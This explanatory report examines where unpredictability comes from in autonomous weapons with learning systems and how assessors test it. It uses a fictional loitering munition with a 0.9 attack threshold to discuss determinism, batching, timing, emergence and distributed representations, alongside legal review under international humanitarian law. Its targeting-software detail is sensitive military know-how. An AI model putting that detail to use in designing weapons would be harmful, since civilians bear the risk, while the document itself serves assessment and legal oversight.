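# Unpredictability in autonomous weapons that use learning systems: its sources and how it is assessed

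## What a learning weapon is and what it means to predict one

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. People still build it, choose where to send it and switch it on, but they do not choose the particular object it strikes or the exact moment. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons, such as landmines, for generations. Newer ones increasingly contain learning systems, which are software whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training on data rather than on rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell from the code of such software what the weapon will do, so those who must approve the weapon or answer for its use have to find out in other ways.

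### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have argued for about a decade over how to describe these weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 is now the nearest thing to an agreed description. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines that paragraph. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Dutch foreign minister, whose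 country oversaw the talks, said 128 countries backed the text, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The phrase "operating together" is loose. It replaced "functionally integrated combination", the wording of an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Sari reads the older wording as covering only the parts that a weapon needs in order to work. It would exclude a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording could cover a whole network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. The group's chair maintained that the meaning is the same, but Sari doubts it. The question matters in practice to an assessor, who cannot predict a system's behaviour without first settling where the system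 begins and ends.

The wording does not require the weapon to learn. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the basic mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, weight or some other signal, and the weapon applies force if the signal fits a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The matching may or may not use learning software. A mine, for example, responds to weight or contact. The ICRC also includes close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and active protection systems, which do much the same for a vehicle. Many such weapons follow fixed rules.

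Most existing autonomous weapons have also been used in narrow surroundings. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. Mines are the main exception. These limits keep the range of possible events small, but they are now loosening. The ICRC points to artificial intelligence in targeting, to swarms, and to offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Autonomous weapons are therefore gaining learning software as they move into more difficult surroundings, and each change makes the other harder to assess.

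### How a network learns and what its score means

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that make up a camera image go in at one end, the network multiplies and adds them many times over, and a few numbers come out at the other. The multipliers are its parameters, and there may be millions of them. At the start of training their values are arbitrary. The developers feed in an image that a person has labelled "truck", measure how far the output lies from that label, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols, each parameter w becomes

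w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that parameter, and η is a small step size. After a great many repetitions the network usually labels the training images well and, if the data were good, new images too. At no point does anyone write down what a truck looks like.

The output takes the form of scores. In a common arrangement the network produces one raw number z for each class of object in its training labels, and a last formula, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

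score for class i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Suppose the raw numbers for one object are 4.0 for "armoured vehicle", 1.2 for "truck" and 0.5 for "background". The score for "armoured vehicle" is then about 54.6 / (54.6 + 3.3 + 1.6), or 0.92. If a shadow falls across the object and the raw numbers become 3.8, 1.5 and 0.5, the score drops to 0.88.

The score of 0.92 measures the support for "armoured vehicle" relative to the other available classes. The formula does not guarantee a 92 per cent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle. Because the scores have to add up to 1, the system gives a full set of them even to an object of a kind that never appeared in training.

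Developers can freeze the network's parameters when training ends, so that the weapon uses the same network that was tested. They can also let the parameters keep changing during use, in which case the test results describe an earlier version of the network. The ICRC is especially concerned about such weapons, whose functioning may change after an attack has begun.

Freezing a network does not by itself make it predictable. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) distinguished automated systems, which follow if–then rules and always give the same output for the same input, from autonomous ones, which reason probabilistically and may respond to one input with a range of behaviours. The distinction is useful, but it conflates repeatability with predictability. A frozen network performs fixed calculations and may well give the same output whenever it receives the same image, but nobody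 knows what that output will be until they have tried the image, and testing every image is impossible. The distinction also doesn't match the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes landmines even though they follow a very simple rule.

### The example munition

Invented cases are an established way to think about these weapons. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), collects realistic situations in which armed forces might use them. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists four workshops on those scenarios for delegates in Geneva.

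Consider, then, a fictional munition. An operator marks an area on a map and launches it. For 30 minutes it circles, and within that time and that area it may strike armoured vehicles and nothing else. Its software has three parts:

- a recogniser, which is a frozen neural network and gives each object in the camera picture a score for "armoured vehicle";
- a tracker, which links the sightings in successive pictures, so that the software treats a vehicle moving along a road as one object and not as hundreds;
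- a rule, written by hand, which permits attack on a tracked object when its score is above 0.9.

The rule allows the munition to attack an object that scores 0.92, but not the same object when a shadow across it brings the score down to 0.88. The rule is simple and fixed, but what it permits depends on the network's score. The permitted targets are vehicles with crews inside, so the munition also meets the part of the Geneva wording about loss of life.

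### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a weapon unpredictable can mean at least three different things. UNIDIR wrote of "significant ambiguity" on this point in *Mystery Machines* (2020), its announcement of a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In that study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Holland Michel asks what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable, and how predictable a weapon has to be for a given use.

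The operator has three things to predict. The first is the system's technical performance, meaning whether the recogniser will score objects as well over the marked area as it did in the tests. The second is the operating environment, meaning which objects will enter the area during those 30 minutes, in what light, and close to what. The operator cannot know this in detail, and uses a munition that searches because not all the vehicles' positions are known. The third is the effects of the strike. Even a strike on the right vehicle may set off the ammunition inside it, or kill a family that has stopped alongside.

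A weapon can be predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another, as landmines show. A landmine's technical performance is easy to predict, since enough weight sets it off, but the people who lay it cannot predict who will step on it or in which year. The resulting harm led many states to ban anti-personnel mines. Similarly, even with a flawless recogniser, the munition's operator would know little more about who will drive into the area or stand near the target. An accuracy figure measures only technical performance. A smaller area, a shorter flight and better knowledge of who lives there reduce the remaining unpredictability more than further training does. The senses also interact, because an unfamiliar environment can make the recogniser perform worse.

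In assessment, predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do, or how often it will do it, in stated conditions. An assessor may be able to say that on clear days the recogniser will mistake about two trucks in a hundred for armoured vehicles, without being able to say which two. In a statement that UNIDIR released with a later report, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is a fair warning about individual failures, but it would be too strong as a claim about failure rates, because tests can put limits on those for as long as the conditions stay the same.

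Reliability differs from predictability in that it measures how consistently a system does what its makers intended. A recogniser that misses every vehicle in fog is unreliable there but entirely predictable, so the operator can keep the munition on the ground until the fog lifts. Understandability, a third property, is how well people can explain why a system did what it did, or, in Holland Michel's phrase, whether it acts "for intelligible reasons". Investigators might work out exactly why the munition struck a bus when nobody had expected it to, and a long test record might support good forecasts about a network whose inner workings nobody can explain. Podar and Colijn (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list the corresponding faults separately, as unpredictability, lack of transparency and operational unreliability.

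People disagree about how predictable and explainable an autonomous weapon must be. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under that standard, predicting a weapon's effects well would not be enough if people could not also explain them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs when someone runs the same recorded input again. For example, an engineer might replay a stored video from the munition's camera twice, and the recogniser might return 0.91 the first time and 0.89 the second, so the rule permits an attack on one run but not the other. Engineers call the variation stochastic when a probability distribution can describe it.

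Other uncertainty remains even when the software always gives the same output for the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data or models could reduce it. If the training images contained no combine harvesters, the developers have little idea what score one will get, but they can reduce that uncertainty by collecting pictures of them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input itself. A distant vehicle in a dust cloud may cover a dozen pixels that would fit a tank or a loaded truck equally well, and more training images would not restore the detail that the camera did not record.

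Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody wrote into any of its parts and that no part shows on its own. Suppose a tank drives behind a barn and a bus comes out on the other side. The recogniser scored the tank correctly, the tracker linked two sightings that were close together, and the rule compared the score with 0.9. Together, they may apply the tank's score of 0.95 to the bus.

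Distribution shift, finally, is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. For example, the developers may have gathered their images in summer, but the munition flies over snow. Even sound test results may then be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave.

### Why the law needs a forecast

Three principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target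 and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, as far as feasible.

Commanders normally apply these principles to a target they have chosen, but with an autonomous weapon they must apply them before anyone knows what the target will be. The ICRC concludes that when they activate the weapon, they must judge whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole period, allowing for foreseeable changes. For the munition, that means considering everything that might plausibly drive through the area in half an hour. The ICRC thinks this judgement is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

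There is disagreement over whether the law should mention predictability by name. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC defended a draft requirement that targeting functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". The group's chair acknowledged, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations did not regard all the draft's terms as agreed humanitarian law.

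### The order of an assessment

Assessment has six steps: inspect, measure, test, review, restrict and monitor. Assessors would first inspect the munition by replaying recorded video to see whether the scores repeat, examining what the recogniser, the tracker and the rule pass to one another, and looking inside the network as far as current methods allow. They would then measure how uncertain the scores are and how much of that uncertainty more data could remove. They would test the munition only after this, because inspection and measurement show which situations to include. For example, a test plan written without examining the tracker might omit the case of a bus hidden behind a barn.

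The tests produce error rates for stated conditions. Lawyers need these rates for the legal review, which examines whether the state could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct this review. The review gives reasons to restrict the area, duration, weather and type of target, so that the weapon is used only in conditions the tests covered. People monitor the weapon once it is in service. If its software changes or it is moved to a new region, the process starts again with testing, because the existing error rates describe a different weapon or a different place.

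## Check whether the same input gives the same output

An assessor's first check on the example munition is a replay test. Engineers record all the sensor data from a trial flight, feed the recording into the munition's software on the same model of processor, and save the output. They repeat this, perhaps a thousand times. If every run gives the same output, the software is deterministic for that recording. If the outputs differ, the engineers need to find out why before they trust any later test, because a fault that appears in only some runs is hard to trace and the munition may have passed a test by luck.

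The result depends on how strictly engineers compare the outputs. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and changed only the software that does the arithmetic. The raw outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted labels stayed the same. For the munition, engineers should compare the exact bits, the scores and the decision to permit an attack, because scores can vary for a long time before one crosses 0.9.

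Testers should also run this check on the kind of processor the munition uses. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism, where one machine gives the same output every time, from reproducibility, where different machines give the same output. Software can be deterministic without being reproducible, so a thousand matching runs on a laboratory workstation are weak evidence of how it will behave on the munition's processor.

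### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store the numbers in a network with a limited count of digits and round after every operation. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. In double precision, a common format that holds about 16 significant decimal digits,

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1, but

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 0.

In the second case the computer starts by adding 1 to −10^16. The exact answer is −9,999,999,999,999,999, but at that size the format can represent only even whole numbers. The answer is halfway between two of them, and the rounding rule gives −10^16, so the 1 is lost. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a less extreme case, in which eight numbers that should cancel to zero produced 102 different sums over 10,000 shuffles.

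A recogniser computes its score from a very large number of such additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small cores and then combines the partial sums. If it combines them in the order the cores finish, the last digits can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly not why trained language models give varying outputs, although many people take it to be the whole explanation. The usual operations combine the parts in a fixed order, and one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same bits every time. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) also got bit-identical outputs when rerunning four image classifiers and a text model. An assessor can therefore expect a frozen recogniser to give exactly the same output for the same picture when it runs on one processor and gets one picture at a time, and should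 treat any difference as a fault to trace.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit whole numbers anyway to make them run faster on small processors. In the Raspberry Pi tests, the converted networks gave byte-identical outputs across different boards and arithmetic software. The same does not hold on some x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers, where one instruction caps intermediate sums that grow too large.

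However, conversion produces a slightly different recogniser. Rane compared converted classifiers with their originals on 7,854 images. Four of the 8-bit versions stayed within one percentage point of the original's accuracy, but between 2.4 and 4.1 per cent of their individual decisions changed. One of them corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Developers choose the scaling for such a conversion from a small sample of images, and two versions made from different samples disagreed on 3.4 per cent of inputs. Tests of the original network therefore cannot replace tests of the version that will fly.

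### Batches

A server that runs a language model processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. Thinking Machines Lab measured how this affects the output of a large open model, Qwen3-235B. They switched off the sampling randomness, so that the model always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and sent the same short prompt 1,000 times. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

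The answers differed because the batch size changed. The arithmetic routines split up each sum in whichever way is fastest for the current batch size, so a busier server adds the same numbers in a different order. The server would have given the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the other users send. The researchers fixed this with routines that keep the same order of addition for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the fix, and 42 after some tuning.

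The munition's processor doesn't handle other users' inputs, but it may still process several of its own in a batch. If the recogniser cuts every object out of the picture and scores them all together, a tank's score could depend, in its last digits, on how many other vehicles are in view. An ordinary replay would miss this because the recording contains the same vehicles every time, so the engineers would also need to replay the tank's image in batches of different sizes. The effect is probably small, since no decision changed on any of the five models when Rane changed the batch size from 1 to 32.

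### Timing

Differences in timing can affect the output far more than rounding errors do, because they change which data the software uses. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects that a detector has found in the camera images. Even if the camera delivers the same images on two runs, the planner acts on the second image instead of the third when the detector runs a little slowly.

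Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, ran a test similar to the munition's replay test. They replayed one recorded drive, including its laser scans, through software that estimates a vehicle's position, 100 times on each of four processors. The results were identical across runs on one processor and varied noticeably on two others. The fourth, a small ARM chip, was too slow to keep up, and its position estimates were badly wrong. When the researchers forced the software's components to run in a fixed order, all runs on all four processors gave the same results.

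*Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) examined an example brake assistant supplied by the consortium behind a car-software standard. Its five components passed data along a chain, and new data could overwrite old data before the next component had read it. Over 20 runs, the share of lost or mismatched data ranged from 0.018 per cent to 22.25 per cent. A specification in the standard could deal with one source of the variation, but later releases removed that specification, according to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026).

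A replay that supplies one picture, waits for the result and then supplies the next hides timing faults. To find them, engineers need a second replay that delivers the data at its original speed while the processor carries its normal load. If repeated runs give different outputs at the original speed but the same outputs step by step, timing is the likely cause.

### Deliberate randomness and the training seed

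Some software uses random numbers on purpose. Language models usually pick each word at random from the probable next words. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a lift dispatcher that searches for good assignments partly at random, and a robot arm whose controller turns random noise into movements. The munition's tracker might similarly use random guesses about where a hidden vehicle has gone. This kind of variation is the easiest to deal with, because a program normally computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the program saves the seed, engineers can reproduce the numbers later.

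Training uses a seed too, typically to set the starting parameters and the order of the images. Replays can't show how this seed affected the network, because a frozen network keeps whatever parameters its training produced. The effect can be large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting parameters led to vastly different final models. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compared 1,000 models built with and without enforced repeatability, and found more variation from training than from running the trained model. So if the munition's developers retrain the recogniser, even on the same images, they have a new recogniser, and the old replays and error rates don't carry over to it.

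### Variation with and without a probability

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, point out that a non-deterministic process need not be stochastic, because people can't always use probability theory to reason about its outcomes. They give the example of PyTorch, a popular software library for machine learning, which chooses during training how to run the code fastest on the machine at hand, and nobody has a probability distribution for those choices.

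An average of the brake assistant's 20 error rates would be a poor predictor of the error rate in a car with a different processor load. For the same reason, the engineers would have to show that the munition's rate of variation stays stable across processor loads, temperatures and software versions before they could quote it as a probability.

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa also observe that legal writing on machine learning mostly considers individual decisions and the error rate of a particular model. They want lawyers to consider the whole distribution of outcomes that the training process could have produced. In their example, many models trained by the same procedure each give credit scores to two people. The two sets of scores overlap, so some models may tell the two people apart while others can't, and examining only one model would not reveal this. They also cite experiments in which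 Qian and colleagues repeatedly trained models with the same data and seed. Measures of fairness between groups still varied by up to 12.6 per cent, and in some cases one model met a US legal standard that another failed.

The paper's argument is mainly about training. It treats a trained model, taken alone, as deterministic, but the 80 answers from one language model show that this is too simple once the model is running on a real server. That strengthens the case for looking at distributions. A reviewer who sees one successful replay of the munition should ask about the other 999 and, if the developers plan to retrain the recogniser, about how much the retrained versions differ. The paper presents the study of distributions as an addition to the study of single outcomes. In war, single outcomes still have to be studied, because an investigator has to explain why the munition struck a particular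 bus and can't do so from a distribution.

### How often a tiny difference changes the decision

Arithmetic noise changes the munition's decision only if an object's score lies very close to 0.9. Suppose that 2 per cent of objects score between 0.89 and 0.91, spread evenly over that range, and that noise moves a score by at most 0.00001 in either direction. Only scores between 0.89999 and 0.90001 can then end up on both sides of the threshold. That band is 0.00002 wide, a thousandth of the whole range, so the share of objects at risk is

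0.02 × (0.00002 / 0.02) = 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000. This is an upper limit, as many objects in the band will fall on the same side in every run.

The answer depends on how much noise is assumed. Suppose a timing fault makes the recogniser use a neighbouring picture, and this moves scores by up to 0.005. The band is then 0.01 wide, and one object in 100 is at risk. The size of a difference can therefore help identify its source. If a replay returned 0.91 on one run and 0.89 on the next, rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would be an unlikely cause, and the engineers should check timing first.

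Evidence from other fields also suggests that the results most likely to change are those close to a threshold. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, on different types of processor. In 85 per cent of the cases where a prediction changed from pass to fail, the structure was nearly the same and had only narrowly crossed a threshold. Rane used this pattern to design a test that needs only 200 images, chosen because the original model had been closest to a tie on them. One 8-bit version of the model changed 51 of those decisions, compared with 10 in a random sample of 200. The munition's engineers can run the same kind of test on recordings in which objects score close to 0.9.

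Assessors should also look for other places where the software chooses between nearly equal options. An object detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes around each object, ranks them by score and keeps the best. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, found that differences within 0.00001 changed the ranking and therefore the final detections. A fixed rule for sorting the boxes solved the problem with almost no loss of speed.

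### When each action changes the next input

A rate of one object in 50,000 can matter because the munition scores the same object repeatedly. At 30 pictures a second, a 30-minute flight produces 54,000 pictures. If the same proportion held for individual scores, a munition with one object always in view would produce about one borderline score per flight. Usually this would only shift a decision by a thirtieth of a second. But the munition acts on its decisions, so if it turns towards the object on one run and keeps circling on the other, its camera soon takes quite different pictures and the two runs no longer have the same input.

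The language model's 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A difference in the last digits of a score had changed which token the model chose. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the answers kept diverging, and by the end there were 80 versions.

A small difference can also grow gradually. If each cycle of looking and steering multiplies a difference in heading by 1.5, a difference of 0.00001 degrees exceeds one degree after 29 cycles. A well-designed steering system corrects small deviations instead, for example by halving them each cycle. A decision threshold doesn't correct them, because the software either permits the attack or doesn't.

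A recording can't reveal this growth, because it supplies the same next picture whatever the munition does. Engineers need a simulator that redraws the scene after every action, but simulators can also give different results when a run is repeated. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one driving simulation 30 times and got different results even with artificial sensor noise switched off, partly because computation times varied. Valle and colleagues cite a study in which repeated runs disagreed for up to 74 per cent of driving tests in some configurations. They also found that when they cut a failed run down to the part needed to cause the failure, the shorter version often reproduced the failure more reliably.

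### Repeatable systems and predictable ones

Passing the replay test doesn't make the munition predictable, because the test covers only recorded inputs. The operator also has to worry about new objects, and nobody knows how the recogniser will score one until they have tried it. Nor does the test show whether a score is right. Even if each of Rane's two conversions of one network always gave the same output for the same input, the two would still disagree on about one input in thirty.

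A system can also be random and fairly predictable. Gunners can't say exactly where the next artillery shell will land, because the charge and the wind vary a little from shot to shot, but they know the spread well enough to plan by it. If a munition's tracker uses random guesses and loses track of 3 vehicles in 100 over a long series of trials, an assessor can forecast about 3 losses in 100 under the same conditions, with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials. I think this forecast is more useful to a commander than a perfect replay of one flight, because the commander needs to know how often the tracker will fail.

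### When repeatability is worth its cost

Outside live operation, forcing the software to repeat itself is nearly always worthwhile. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, list the main uses: auditors can replay an exact response, programmers can trace a fault, and testers can tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. A slower replay only takes more computer time. Sagmeister and colleagues devised their controlled order of execution for this kind of work and do not offer it for robots in service.

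The choice is harder in flight, because speed affects performance. If repeatable arithmetic slowed the recogniser as much as the tuned repair slowed the language model, from 26 seconds to 42, a munition that could handle 30 pictures a second would manage about 19, and the tracker would have fewer sightings to link. Fixed timing can also cause delays. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, each component delivers its result after a set delay, even if it finishes early, so the planner works with slightly older information. Where a measure has little drawback, as with a fixed sorting rule or 8-bit arithmetic that the developers wanted anyway, there is little reason not to use it.

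Making output repeatable also slows systems down less than it used to, at least for language models. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for repeatable output, in a batch of eleven, cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had reported a method that kept the output repeatable and handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than the earlier repair.

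If making the munition fully repeatable would still slow it too much, its developers can have it save the seeds, the order and timing of messages, and the pictures the recogniser used. Investigators could then reconstruct a particular flight closely, even though the next flight might go differently.

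## Find behaviour that arises only when the parts act together

A munition whose replays all match can still show emergent behaviour. An assessor won't see this behaviour by inspecting the recogniser, the tracker and the rule separately. In a post for the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series on military AI from West Point's Lieber Institute, Daniel Trusilo argues that complex AI systems are likely to show emergent behaviour in real conflicts. Such behaviour makes it harder to apply the principles of reliability and transparency that armed forces have adopted.

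What counts as a part depends on the level. Inside the recogniser, the parts are the network's units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes on a single number. Inside the munition, they are the recogniser, the tracker and the rule. In a group of munitions sharing an area, each munition is a part.

Parts at any level can be context-dependent, meaning they respond differently to the same thing when something around it changes. A tank's score might drop because a bus has entered the picture, even though the tank looks the same. Testing a part shows only how it responds in the contexts tested.

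### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two different claims. One is weak emergence, which Bedau (1997) defines in *Weak Emergence*: a state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and outside conditions, "but only by simulation". His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The rules don't include movement, yet a five-cell pattern called the glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and produces gliders and other debris. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run the game.

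Strong emergence is the claim that behaviour can't be derived from the parts even in principle. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) thinks consciousness is the only clear example, and lists connectionist networks (an older name for neural networks) among the cases where derivation is possible. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". Nothing in the munition requires strong emergence to explain it, because the recogniser does arithmetic, and anyone with its parameters and a picture can work out the score. Describing a weapon's behaviour as emergent therefore gives no reason to think it can't be tested.

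Bedau and Chalmers also differ over weak emergence. Chalmers calls behaviour weakly emergent if it is unexpected, which depends on the observer. Bedau's definition depends only on whether the behaviour can be predicted without going through every step, which even an infinitely fast calculator would have to do if there were no shortcut. His version is more useful in assessment because it still applies once the behaviour is familiar. Engineers who have seen a tracker confuse two vehicles will not be surprised to see it again, but they still have to run the tracker to find out when it happens.

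However, a simulation needs the outside conditions as well as the rules. To work out what the munition will do on a given flight, it would need the movement of every vehicle in the area, which the operator doesn't know. Simulation can show how the munition behaves in many invented half-hour scenarios, but not which of them will occur. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a talk from Australia's defence research organisation, Reid adds that some fully deterministic systems can't be analysed component by component, and warns that trying to do so smooths away the behaviour that matters most.

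### Abilities that appear suddenly

Writers on language models often use "emergent" in yet another sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, applied it to abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' trend. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

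Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps may come from how researchers score the models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing measures show sharp jumps where smoother measures of the same models show steady progress. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³, so values of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 for p give about 1, 8 and 80 per cent. The apparent leap would need no jump in p, only a gain of just under 20 percentage points per doubling in size at first and about 13 points per doubling after that.

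The argument doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and still found a tipping point on two sets of exam questions.

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence". In physics and biology, they argue, it means that a simpler description of the whole becomes possible, as when engineers treat water as a fluid and ignore its molecules, and it needn't involve a jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt this standard and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. The dispute matters little for a frozen recogniser, which doesn't grow in service. It does matter if the developers replace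 the recogniser with a larger one, because they can't assume that its behaviour will continue the trend of the earlier versions.

### How units share the work

A recogniser's network can represent a gun barrel as a pattern across many units rather than with a single unit, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns. Engineers call this a distributed representation.

A toy example shows how it makes the network context-dependent. Suppose that one layer has only two units and must record three features: a gun barrel, a crane arm and a row of passenger windows. Each feature, when present, adds a fixed pair of numbers to the two units:

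- barrel: (1, 0)
- crane arm: (−0.5, 0.87)
- windows: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a barrel, the next layer multiplies the units' values by the barrel's pair and adds the results. With a barrel alone, the reading is 1. With a crane arm alone, it is −0.5, which a common step in neural networks turns into 0, correctly indicating no barrel. But with a barrel and a crane arm together, the reading falls to 0.5, although the barrel hasn't changed. If all three features are present, the pairs cancel out and both units are 0, as they would be for an empty field.

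In general, if feature i has strength f_i and direction w_i, with each direction of length 1, the reading for feature k is

f_k + Σ_{j≠k} f_j (w_k · w_j).

The sum is interference from the other features. It disappears when the directions are at right angles, but a layer with two units has room for only two such directions. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the arrangement is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on it. Superposition works well as long as the features are rare and seldom occur together. Real layers have far more units, so any two features usually overlap much less than in the example, though many small overlaps can add up.

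The risk for the munition comes from unusual combinations of features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are natural candidates for sharing units, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Training doesn't treat safety-critical features differently unless the developers build that distinction into the data or the error measure. A crossroads with a tank, a mobile crane and a bus may be rare in the training images but common near a front line.

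Some units in real networks respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (2020) reported one, shown in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?*, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units are widespread, but they don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that they also appear when features have directions at right angles to each other that don't line up with individual units. In that case one feature needn't disturb another, so an assessor can't infer interference from the mixed units alone and has to test for it.

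*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports such a test, in which researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places into a picture of a living room. The object detector sometimes missed the elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. It also mislabelled or missed other objects that the elephant didn't touch. The detector is old and the pasted pictures were odd, so the result is little guide to how often a modern recogniser would fail. It does show that one object's score can depend on another object at the far side of the picture. This dependence can change more than the last digits of a score, unlike the batch effect in replays.

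Mixed units can also cause a model to attach a feature to the wrong object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found units in a model that processes images and text that responded to any of several shapes or colours, and warned that this could cause ambiguity when the model has to match properties to objects. If a tank and a lorry are side by side, the recogniser might detect a barrel somewhere in the picture and raise the lorry's score because of it.

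### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training rewards correct outputs but does not specify how a network's units should combine to produce them. Two networks that agree on familiar images can therefore give different outputs on unfamiliar ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that perform about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

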